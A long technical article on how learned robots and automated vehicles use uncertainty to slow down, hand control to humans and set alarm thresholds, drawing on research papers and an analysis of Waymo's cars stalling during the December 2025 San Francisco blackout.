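Halving a vehicle's speed cuts both its braking distance and the energy of a collision to a quarter. It also gives the runtime monitor more time to detect a problem. Suppose an agent has 20 metres of clear ground ahead and can brake at 4 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it can delay braking by 0.75 seconds. At 5 m/s it needs only 3.1 metres and can delay braking by about 3.4 seconds.

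By the same calculation, an agent whose monitor takes three seconds to raise an alarm has to stay below about 5.4 m/s to stop within the 20 metres.

The extra time is most useful when evidence accumulates with time, as with a score averaged over several camera images. But some evidence comes only with movement. A robot that detects ice by wheel slip may have to travel some distance first, and a slower robot takes longer to do so.

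### From a collision forecast to a speed

Kahn and colleagues developed an early method for tying speed to uncertainty. They wanted robots to learn to avoid obstacles by trial and error. A robot has to hit things to learn what a collision looks like, so it should hit them gently. Their method works as follows:

1. A neural network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and outputs a number *f*. The sigmoid function, L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts this number into a probability of collision. An output of 0 means 50%, and a large negative output means almost no risk.
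2. The researchers train several networks, each on a different random sample of the recorded runs, so that their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty.
3. They also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. Several passes through one network then give several slightly different outputs. Dropout is cheap but tends to underestimate uncertainty, while an ensemble small enough to run on a robot gives inaccurate estimates, so the method combines them.
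4. The program takes the mean and standard deviation of all the outputs and calculates a cautious probability, P = L(mean + λ × standard deviation). The designer chooses the weight λ.
5. The program multiplies P by a collision cost proportional to the square of the speed, then adds a cost for missing the task's target speed. The planner, which uses model predictive control, picks the movement sequence with the lowest total.

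The fourth step adds the standard deviation before applying the sigmoid, because the sigmoid shrinks differences between outputs far from zero. Suppose five networks output −15, −12.5, −10, −7.5 and −5. These outputs differ widely, but the sigmoid turns all of them into probabilities below 1%. With a weight of 3, adding the standard deviation before the sigmoid gives a cautious probability of 65%, compared with 0.9% when it is added after.

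To see the effect on speed, take a robot with a target of 10 m/s and an illustrative total cost of (v − 10)² + 4Pv². The first term penalises missing the target speed, and the second penalises likely, fast collisions. The cost is lowest at v = 10/(1 + 4P). If the mean output is −3 and the weight is 1, the best speeds are:

| Standard deviation of the outputs | Cautious probability | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
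| Ignored | 0.05 | 8.4 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 7.7 m/s |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.3 m/s |

The average forecast is the same in all three rows, so disagreement alone takes the speed from 7.7 to 3.3 m/s. The robot needs no alarm threshold, because its speed falls smoothly as the networks diverge. It also never quite stops. Even if a collision were certain, this formula would give a speed of 2 m/s, so a designer who wants the robot to halt needs a separate rule. (The example keeps P fixed, whereas the real planner calculates it afresh for every sequence of movements.)

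### Tests on drones and model cars

Kahn and colleagues first simulated a four-rotor drone that had to fly past a pillar at 0.5 m/s, guided by a 16-by-16-pixel image. They used 50 networks. With λ at zero, the drone came close to its target speed but had fast collisions during training. Positive values of λ made the collisions slower, but high values also slowed learning, and with the highest values the drone never reached its best performance.

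To test whether any penalty on speed would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone slower but no safer. A constant of 100, which pushes every collision probability close to 1, made it safer but much too slow. Increasing the collision penalty while ignoring uncertainty did not help either. The benefit therefore depended on the drone slowing down where its uncertainty was high.

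The researchers could run only five networks fast enough on a real drone, which had a target speed of 1.6 m/s. Each experiment began with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in a crash. Across five repeats, the drone had substantially fewer collisions when λ was 2 than when it was 0, especially at higher speeds. With λ at 2, it also took longer to approach the target speed and was still below it at the end.

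A tenth-scale car with a target speed of 1.2 m/s had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 m/s when it took uncertainty into account. It drove about as fast as the version that ignored uncertainty, and both finished almost 70% of their runs without a collision. The researchers trained each version only twice, for about 15 minutes each time, so the 13% is weak evidence. All these tests counted crashes during learning, when most of the surroundings were still unfamiliar. They didn't measure how a fully trained policy responds to something new.

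The same laboratory later tried a related idea on a faster car. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a tenth-scale car to drive over rough ground. Several networks, called critics, each predicted the whole range of rewards an action might bring. The policy learned to maximise the average of the worst outcomes in the critics' pooled predictions.

When the critics' predictions are pooled, disagreement among them can lower the average of the worst outcomes. If four critics are certain of a reward of 100 and a fifth is certain of a crash worth 0, the mean is 80, but the average of the worst fifth of outcomes is 0. The car also began with tight limits on its actions, which widened only as the critics became confident that actions near the limits were safe. Compared with other training methods, this more than halved the failures during training and almost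 eliminated those at high speed. The trained car was also over 10% faster, perhaps because crashes disrupt learning.

### Switching to caution, or steering around the unknown

In other early work, *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) gave a robot two ways of driving. In familiar kinds of surroundings, a neural network let it drive 50% faster than a cautious baseline. When the camera image gave a high reconstruction error, the robot went back to cautious driving, so it could safely collect images of the new place and add them to its training data. The threshold matters more here than it does for a gradual slowdown, because crossing it changes the robot's behavior all at once.

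Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, objected that suddenly switching to a safety controller can make a vehicle uncomfortable to ride in and hard to predict. They extended Kahn and colleagues' method to moving obstacles that represented pedestrians in a simulation. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, predicted the risk of collision for 11 possible headings. The planner weighed the average risk, the variance of the predictions and the time to reach the goal.

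The uncertainty score rose when the researchers corrupted what the agent observed. It averaged 0.36 in conditions like those in training, 0.82 with added noise and 2.41 when the pedestrian's position was hidden. Uncertainty was highest in the pedestrian's direction, so the agent kept farther from the pedestrian. When the data was noisy, or when position or velocity was hidden, it had fewer collisions than an agent that ignored uncertainty. When observations dropped out at random, the two agents had about the same collision rate.

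A planner that avoids uncertain regions may still have to slow down when it can't steer around them. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, used three networks to predict where pedestrians would walk and kept a simulated robot out of the range of likely positions. In one run, the robot first turned to avoid oncoming people. When it could find no safe path, it slowed down until a pedestrian had crossed.

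The size of that range reflects two kinds of uncertainty. In an ensemble like this one, the average of the variances that the networks predict measures randomness, such as whether a person will turn left or right. The variance between the networks' mean predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. Nayak and Eskandarian used the total, so their robot would be equally careful around a familiar but erratic pedestrian and an unfamiliar one.

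### Off-road driving in 2026

Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, tied speed to learned uncertainty on a full-size off-road vehicle that had satellite-navigation waypoints but no map. The system combines a learned model of the vehicle's motion with a planner, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent.

The model predicts the vehicle's path over the next five seconds and how far it might stray from that path. The planner compares about 18,000 possible paths. Along each one, it checks the predicted position and several points about two standard deviations away, then uses the worst result. Suppose a gap leaves 0.6 metres of clearance on each side. If the vehicle might stray by 1 metre at 8 m/s but only 0.4 metres at 3 m/s, it can pass safely only at the lower speed. In an open field, straying by 1 metre does no harm, so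 the vehicle can drive fast.

This differs from penalising uncertainty wherever it occurs, which Gibson and colleagues found hard to tune. They argue that a fast vehicle's position is always uncertain, but that the uncertainty matters only near a hazard.

In the longest test described in detail, the vehicle covered about 3.3 km of fields, trees and trail in about 8.7 minutes, an average of 6.2 m/s. It sped up on the open trail, where a safety limiter cut the throttle at 13.4 m/s, and slowed down among the trees. It also stopped and reversed at a creek because reflections from the water looked like a deep ditch.

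In another test, the vehicle squeezed between a tree and a ditch more than a metre deep. An earlier version, with hand-written speed limits and no planning for uncertainty, had rolled into that ditch. The comparison is encouraging but not controlled, because the vehicle flattens the vegetation each time it passes and the researchers chose examples where its perception was working well.

They also measured what caution costs on clear trails, by halving the safety margin from two standard deviations to one:

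| Trail | Average speed, full margin | Average speed, half margin | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 km | 9.5 m/s | 10.75 m/s | 25 of 204 seconds |
| Just over 1 km | 10.3 m/s | 11 m/s | 6 of 99 seconds |

The larger margin therefore made the first trip about 14% longer. One pair of runs on each trail is too few to measure how much it improved safety.

The model's uncertainty measures the ordinary randomness of the vehicle's motion, averaged over the terrain in its training data, rather than novelty. The model did not distinguish mud from firm ground. When the vehicle drove from a grove of trees into an open muddy field, it slid sideways at up to 5 m/s, which the model had not predicted. The vehicle hit nothing, and once it was sliding, the planner left more room in that direction.

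The system directly handles one kind of uncertainty, which is ground that its sensors haven't seen properly. It treats this ground as a deadly obstacle that the whole five-second path has to avoid. At 10 m/s, that requires about 50 metres of visible, safe ground. On trails, this rule limited the speed more than anything else.

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the hidden parts of the map. Its network, trained on recordings of expert drivers, covers an area 100 metres square and estimates a cost and a maximum safe speed for each 0.4-metre cell. It learns the speeds from how fast the experts drove. For a small sample of cells that no expert entered, the target speed in training is zero, which lowers the limit where nobody has shown that driving is safe.

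The network outputs ranges of cost rather than single values, so the planner can allow for a wrong guess. In tests on a real vehicle, filling in the map and allowing for risk together cut navigation errors by 80% and raised the average speed by 5%. Better information about uncertain ground can therefore make a vehicle both safer and faster, whereas a larger safety margin makes it safer but slower.

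### When the models agree and are wrong

An agent that sets its speed by how much its models disagree will not slow down in an unfamiliar situation if the models agree. Richter and Roy warned in 2017 that ensembles and dropout may give inaccurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data, so they used a separate novelty detector.

Lütjens and colleagues found an example when they trained their agent among simulated pedestrians who moved aside to avoid it, then tested it among pedestrians who did not. The agent's uncertainty hardly rose. One possible reason is that the two kinds of pedestrian look alike from a distance, since both walk in straight lines. Another is that dropout underestimates uncertainty. The researchers also measured the variance of the probabilities themselves, which can hide disagreement for the reason Kahn and colleagues gave. An agent that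 relied on this score would have kept its speed. The earlier car with half its braking force might also have kept its speed if all its models had learned from cars with good brakes.

Uncertainty estimates can also be too high. Kahn and colleagues note that an overly pessimistic robot will be "perpetually scared" and perform poorly, and they suggest that this is one reason their real drone never reached its target speed. A system can limit both errors by combining the smooth response with a fixed speed limit based on how far the robot can see. This limit still protects the robot when the networks make wrong predictions with low uncertainty, but not when the brakes are weaker than the designers assumed.

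### When driving slowly is the hazard

Lütjens and colleagues left speed out of their uncertainty penalty because reducing speed "is not always safe", giving the examples of a highway and of other agents that mean harm. Slowing down on a highway makes a car less likely to hit something ahead but more likely to be hit from behind. If the car has slowed to 15 m/s, a driver 45 metres behind it at 30 m/s has three seconds to react.

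Slowing can also prolong exposure to danger. A delivery robot crossing an eight-metre road is in traffic for four seconds at 2 m/s, but for 16 seconds at 0.5 m/s. If its uncertainty rises halfway across, it should probably keep its speed until it reaches the kerb.

Kahn and colleagues' collision cost doesn't capture these dangers, because it always falls as the robot slows down. On a motorway, a better cost would depend on the difference between the car's speed and the traffic's, and the best response might be to leave a larger gap ahead or take the next exit.

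### Slowing down changes what the policy observes

A policy learns at a particular pace, and a change of pace can itself create novelty. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FreeSpeed* with robot policies trained by imitation, which plan a short series of small movements at a time. The simplest way to slow them is to split each movement into smaller ones, but the robot then sees its surroundings change less at each step than they did in training.

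On four real tasks, such as stacking a cube and pouring almonds, the robot succeeded 93.8% of the time at its normal speed. The researchers then slowed it in the simple way and with their own method, FreeSpeed:

| Requested speed | Success, simple slowing | Actual speed | Success, FreeSpeed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 82.5% | 0.57× | 96.2% | 0.68× |
| 0.3× | 66.2% | 0.37× | 93.8% | 0.47× |
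| 0.2× | 55.0% | 0.25× | 90.0% | 0.40× |

In simulation, the simple method reduced success less. Average success over ten tasks fell from 89% at normal speed to 84% at half speed and 74% at 0.3× speed. On two of the tasks, the robot did better at half speed than at normal speed.

FreeSpeed leaves the policy unchanged and measures how sharply the policy's planned path bends. It slows the robot as requested on straight stretches and keeps movements closer to their original size where the direction changes. Its advantage over simple slowing comes partly from slowing the robot less than requested. But even at about the same actual speed, FreeSpeed succeeded 90.0% of the time (at 0.40×), compared with 66.2% for simple slowing (at 0.37×).

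FreeSpeed slows the robot least while it is grasping or placing something, because planned paths bend most then. This is awkward for a safety fallback, since these are the most delicate phases and often the ones in which an engineer would most want an uncertain robot to be slow.

The experiment did not link speed to a novelty score, but the result suggests a risk for systems that do. If slowing down makes the observations less familiar, the score rises and the robot slows further, until it is barely moving. Hu and colleagues did not test policies trained by reinforcement learning, though any policy trained at only one speed could have the same weakness. Engineers can check for it by recording the novelty score in familiar surroundings at several reduced speeds. They can also include slow runs in training, as Kahn and colleagues did. Their robots began slowly, and their collision network takes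 the planned speed as an input, so it can learn how collision risk changes with speed.

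## When should the agent hand control to a human?

Slowing down gives an agent time to ask a person for help. People can often understand a scene that neither the learned policy nor the backup controller can handle, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But they respond more slowly than software, and each person can attend to only a few machines at once. A handover therefore works only if someone is free to answer and the agent stays safe until they do.

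### Takeover, confirmation and advice

An agent can hand over more or less of its job:

- In a **full takeover**, the human operates the controls until they give them back.
- In a **confirmation**, the agent proposes one decision, such as crossing a junction, and the human approves or rejects it. The agent then carries it out.
- When it asks for **advice**, the agent first reaches a safe state and waits there until the human tells it what to do.

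| Handover | What the human has to understand | What the agent must still do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | The whole situation, including speed and traffic | Stay safe until the human has control | Seconds |
| Confirmation | One question | Ask the right question and carry out the answer | Until the chance to act has passed |
| Advice | The situation, but without time pressure | Stay in its safe state | None, if the state really is safe |

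According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a Waymo robotaxi that is unsure how to proceed contacts a remote team. The operator doesn't drive the car but can send it a signal about the safest action. This requires less of the operator than driving over a video link, but the car must recognise that it is unsure and still be able to drive.

The kinds of handover can also overlap. A car may stop at a junction to have a human confirm a decision, on the assumption that the answer will come within moments. If none comes, the car is in effect waiting for advice, in a spot that wasn't chosen as a place to wait.

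### How long drivers take

Most evidence on full takeovers comes from studies of partly automated driving, usually in simulators. The automation in these studies is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the human's task is much the same.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times reported for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

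Comparisons within the same study show what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Second takeover in the experiment | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound added to or replacing a visual-only request | 1.41 s faster |
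| More time available | 1.35 s slower |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The last row suggests that drivers take longer partly because they have more time, so a driver who took over slowly may have been able to act sooner.

The improvement on a second attempt is less reassuring, because participants in an experiment know that something will probably happen within the hour. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has no such warning, and might well be slower than the participants were.

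Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These times are no longer than the simulator results, but drivers who test automated cars are supposed to be watching the road.

Liang and colleagues also treat takeover time as ending at the driver's first deliberate input, when the driver may still need to check the mirrors and decide what to do. Studies usually define that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

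For this reason, they recommend a time budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The budgets recommended in the experiments they list range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten experiments that also reported takeover times, the recommended budget exceeded the typical takeover time by 6 seconds on average. Seven seconds is a common choice in research, but some studies found that it left drivers poorly aware of their surroundings.

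Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the time drivers need to take over, but worsen when the budget becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

### Which alarms a person can answer in time

Average takeover time is a poor basis for a deadline because some drivers take much longer than average. In one study that Liang and colleagues summarise, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, as response times often do, one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10.3 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 gives a driver ten seconds before the car begins to stop, which would be enough for nearly all of them, but these times only run until the driver first moves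 the wheel or pedal.

The car in the earlier example approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its backup controller can wait until the wall is 20.4 metres away. If the car keeps its speed and a human has to brake instead, a driver who needs 2.72 seconds to respond must get the request about 40 metres from the wall. A driver who needs 7.8 seconds must get it at about 90 metres.

These figures suggest a rough division:

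- With less than about three seconds left, only an automatic fallback is fast enough. The toppling humanoid robot described earlier is in this group.
- Between three and ten seconds, an attentive driver will often respond in time, but the system needs an automatic fallback for the times when they don't.
- With ten seconds or more, most drivers in their seats can take over, although a complicated manoeuvre may need longer.
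- A remote operator may be helping another vehicle when the request arrives, so the agent should be able to wait safely for minutes.

Liang and colleagues favour adaptive time budgets, which would give drivers more warning if the car's cameras detect them holding a phone. This works well for limits that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway. A novelty alarm is harder to schedule because it comes when the novelty score crosses the threshold, and the driver has only whatever time remains. In most cases the agent should therefore start an automatic fallback first and call the human while the fallback runs.

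### Asking within a budget of human time

The agent also has to decide which situations are worth a person's attention. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user set a budget for human interventions and derives the alarm thresholds from it. The robots learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and asked for help during and after training.

The robot requests a takeover when a situation is novel or risky. Novelty is how much several policies, each trained on a different random sample of human demonstrations, disagree about the next action. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete its task from its current state, with later success counting for less. The risk measure covers familiar but difficult situations, such as lowering a ring over a peg.

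The user chooses what share of time steps may trigger a request to the human, such as 1%. The program then sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of the scores from states the robot has already visited. In a simulated test, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Each was close to the chosen 1%, but together they came to nearly 2% because either could trigger a request on its own.

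In that test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All methods started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then trained for 10,000 steps with a human available. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the human had decided when to step in and 24 when the robot had learned only from recorded demonstrations. Removing either the novelty or the risk trigger reduced the number of successes to 49.

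With a human still on call after training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts. The human performed about a fifth of the actions, so the result reflects the human and robot together and provides little evidence of how well the robot could work unsupervised.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the human as C × (L + I), where C is the number of interventions, L is the time lost in switching attention and I is the number of human actions in each intervention. During training, ThriftyDAgger averaged fewer interventions per successful attempt than an earlier method, SafeDAgger (0.88 against 3.89), but more human actions (43.6 against 19.8). ThriftyDAgger therefore burdens the human less only if each switch takes more than about eight time steps. A delay that long is plausible for someone called away from other work, but less so for an operator who is already watching.

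A user study tested the first case. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots in sessions of 350 steps. With three of the methods, they played a card-matching game and stopped whenever a robot asked for help. With the fourth, they watched the robots continuously and chose when to intervene.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
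| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| Human chooses | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |

SafeDAgger hands control to the human when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the human's. LazyDAgger does the same but makes each intervention last longer. ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, though in a study with only ten participants. Three robots using it still occupied their supervisor for about half of the session, so at that rate six robots would take up all of one person's time.

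The method also worked on a real surgical robot that had to use camera images to route a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help, which averaged 0.4 interventions per attempt.

The program sets the thresholds using states that the robot has already visited, so the request rate stays near 1% only while conditions stay similar. If the lighting changes or a new kind of ring arrives, many more states could exceed the old 99th percentile, and the robot would go over its request budget just when it was least familiar with its work. A designer could enforce the budget by raising the threshold, but the robot would then carry on alone through states that would previously have triggered a request.

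### Giving control back to a surgeon

Surgery seems well suited to a full human takeover because a trained person is already at the controls. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that inserts a needle into tissue and hands control to the surgeon when the situation looks unfamiliar.

Like ThriftyDAgger, the system learns by imitation. A program with access to the needle's exact position generated about 100 demonstrations in a simulator. The system trains several policies on the same demonstrations and uses their disagreement as its novelty score. Before each action, a statistical test compares this score with values recorded in familiar conditions. If the difference is significant at the 5% level, the system is designed to hand control to a human.

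Empleo and colleagues tested the detector on dropped needles, badly placed cameras and an artificial tissue pad that moved. It reacted strongly to the cameras. It often ignored pad movement before the needle went in, which was reasonable because the training data included many pad positions and the policy could adjust. When the pad moved after insertion, the disagreement rose sharply.

The dropped needle was harder to detect. In the example shown, the needle fell at step 8 and the alarm came at step 30, so the robot spent 22 steps trying to sew without a needle. Perhaps the robot's arm or the pad mostly hid the needle from the camera. The detector used the highest disagreement among 12 runs at each step, so the delay in a single run could have been longer.

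No surgeon took part, and the researchers let the policy continue after each alarm to observe its behaviour. The experiment therefore provides evidence about detection, but not about whether a surgeon could take over in time. A second safety layer, which limits the needle's movement to a region around the wound, is meant to catch unsafe movements that the detector misses. The simulator could not run this layer live, so the researchers applied it to a recorded movement.

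### Is novelty a good reason to ask?

ThriftyDAgger's results suggest that novelty and risk work better together than alone. A larger comparison casts more doubt on novelty as the main reason to ask. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built YRC-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent decides at every step whether to act or yield to an expert. (YRC stands for "yield and request control".)

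The agent, called the novice, has mastered its training tasks but is tested under changed conditions. It has to learn when to yield control without any prior interaction with the expert. The benchmark covers 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The experts are simulated too. For the mazes and games, they are policies trained by reinforcement learning on the test conditions, and for the robot arms, they are hand-written programs.

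The score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert controls, set at a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. There is no penalty when α is 0, while at α = 1 an agent that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues combined scores for several values of α because the appropriate penalty varies between applications.

One study compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, evaluating more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on the agent's confidence in its action clearly outperformed a learned novelty detector in 10 environments.

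The last result is compatible with the CoinRun study described at the start, where a policy's confidence was a poor guide to unfamiliar states, because needing help is different from being in an unfamiliar state. A novice may need no help with an unfamiliar background but need it badly where two familiar actions look equally good.

All these methods performed far below the best possible level. When Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a yielding policy with access to the expert and the test conditions, performance improved substantially in 10 environments. Such access is unrealistic before deployment, but an agent that keeps learning after deployment could gather similar experience.

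The benchmark makes handover easy. Its experts never tire, and they take control within a single step for a fixed penalty. It also excludes environments where the test conditions could not be imitated well enough to tune the methods. The results are therefore useful for comparing reasons to ask for help, but they probably overstate how much asking human experts would help.

### The theory of asking a mentor

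Experiments can't establish that an agent will ask for help before every irreparable mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied when this can be proved mathematically.

In their setting, an agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

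The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. This makes the goal demanding, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The aim is for expected regret to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question also approaches zero.

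The agent can't learn anything about a new situation unless it resembles an old one. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. In symbols,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. If two situations are close together, using the mentor's action from one in the other reduces the probability of avoiding catastrophe only slightly.

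This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

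Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes there by guessing between two actions. With L equal to 1, each mistake carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. More precisely, it has to belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The algorithm then works like this:

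1. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies and gives each one a weight.
2. At random moments, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree with the answer.
3. At other times, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher weights.
4. It checks how close the current situation is to a stored one in which the mentor chose the action that the candidate proposes.
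5. If none is close enough, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The distance check, which is a novelty detector, limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

For situations described by n numbers, the expected regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to T^(−1/(4n+2)). A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents whose actions determine which situations they meet next, as in reinforcement learning. These agents must both avoid disaster and earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The sequel also improves the rate for questions to T^(−1/(2n+2)).

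These rates say little about practical numbers of questions, because they leave out constants that may be large. But they do show how quickly the problem grows with n. This is the share of a million steps they would give if the constants and logarithms were ignored:

| Numbers describing a situation | 2024 rate | 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

At the 2025 rate, bringing the share down to 10% would take about 10²² steps even if the input had only ten numbers, and a camera image contains thousands. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are weak in such cases and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions.

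The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would crash the car, an agent that matches them would crash it too. And the guarantee assumes that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect novelty detector.

For a fleet, the theory's most important omission is timing. The theory uses the total number of questions in a run and assumes an immediate answer to each, so its guarantee would be the same whether the questions came once an hour or all in one afternoon.

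### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's cars, whose software is not purely reinforcement learning, had a rule to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, where drivers take turns.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the power outage, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. A car at a dark signal would sometimes ask a person to confirm its choice. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and the slow responses added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed cars to pull over.

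The city's account is harsher. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

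Axios put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, fewer than the number said to have stalled. The fleet may have been larger, or the city may have counted some cars more than once.

The cause is not completely clear either. Experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile phone service, which would have cut the cars off from their operators. Waymo blamed the surge in requests and repeated this explanation at the hearing. Both could have contributed. A blackout can lead cars to request help and also disable the network that carries those requests, so a fallback that relies on a remote person needs an automatic backup.

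Asking an operator for confirmation was a sensible precaution on an ordinary day, when a single car would get a reply almost at once. It became harmful when hundreds of cars needed a reply at the same time, because they were left stopped in junctions while they waited.

### Why shared novelty overwhelms operators

The number of operators a fleet needs depends on how often its cars need help. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of an operator's time every two hours. That is 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes, enough to occupy 8.3 operators. If each car needs a minute every six minutes, the same fleet occupies 167 operators.

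On an ordinary day, a few extra staff are enough to keep waits short. If requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, with an average of one minute, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 70 seconds with nine operators and about three seconds with 12. A company could reasonably conclude that 12 operators are enough for 1,000 cars.

A blackout breaks the assumption of independence, because the same event causes all the requests. Suppose 20 operators are on duty when every car starts to need help after five minutes of driving. The operators can answer 20 requests a minute. Once the queue settles, about 100 cars are driving, 20 are getting help and 880 are waiting, for an average of 44 minutes each. A team with more than twice the staff it normally needs can therefore leave most of a fleet standing still. These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined at the hearing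 to give its ratio of operators to cars.

Hiring 167 operators for a rare event would be expensive, and most would have nothing to do on other days. It would be cheaper to apply one operator's answer to many cars. If ten cars meet the same dark traffic signal, an operator could answer once for all of them, which would reduce the number of operators needed from 167 to about 17. A wrong answer would also reach all ten cars, so this approach suits questions about a shared fact, such as whether the power is out, better than questions about whether a particular gap in traffic is safe.

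Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked during smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the hearing, it described better training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

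With fewer requests, the cars make more decisions at junctions on their own. The 7,000 crossings suggest that these decisions were often good enough, although some crossings may have followed a confirmation. The update deals with a kind of novelty Waymo now knows about. An earthquake or a flood would pose different problems, again for hundreds of cars at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told Axios that the company should rehearse such disasters at its test sites and invite city officials to take part.

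## What does a false alarm cost, and where should the threshold be set?

When Waymo reduced its cars' confirmation requests after the San Francisco blackout, it accepted somewhat more risk at each junction in exchange for fewer needless delays. Every alarm threshold involves a similar trade-off. Designers who can roughly estimate the harm from false alarms and from missed alarms can calculate where to set the threshold.

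### What a needless fallback costs

The most obvious effect of a false alarm is lost work, and how much is lost depends on the fallback. A delivery robot loses a few seconds if it pauses briefly, but it fails to make the delivery if it turns back. A drone that deploys a parachute has to abandon the whole flight.

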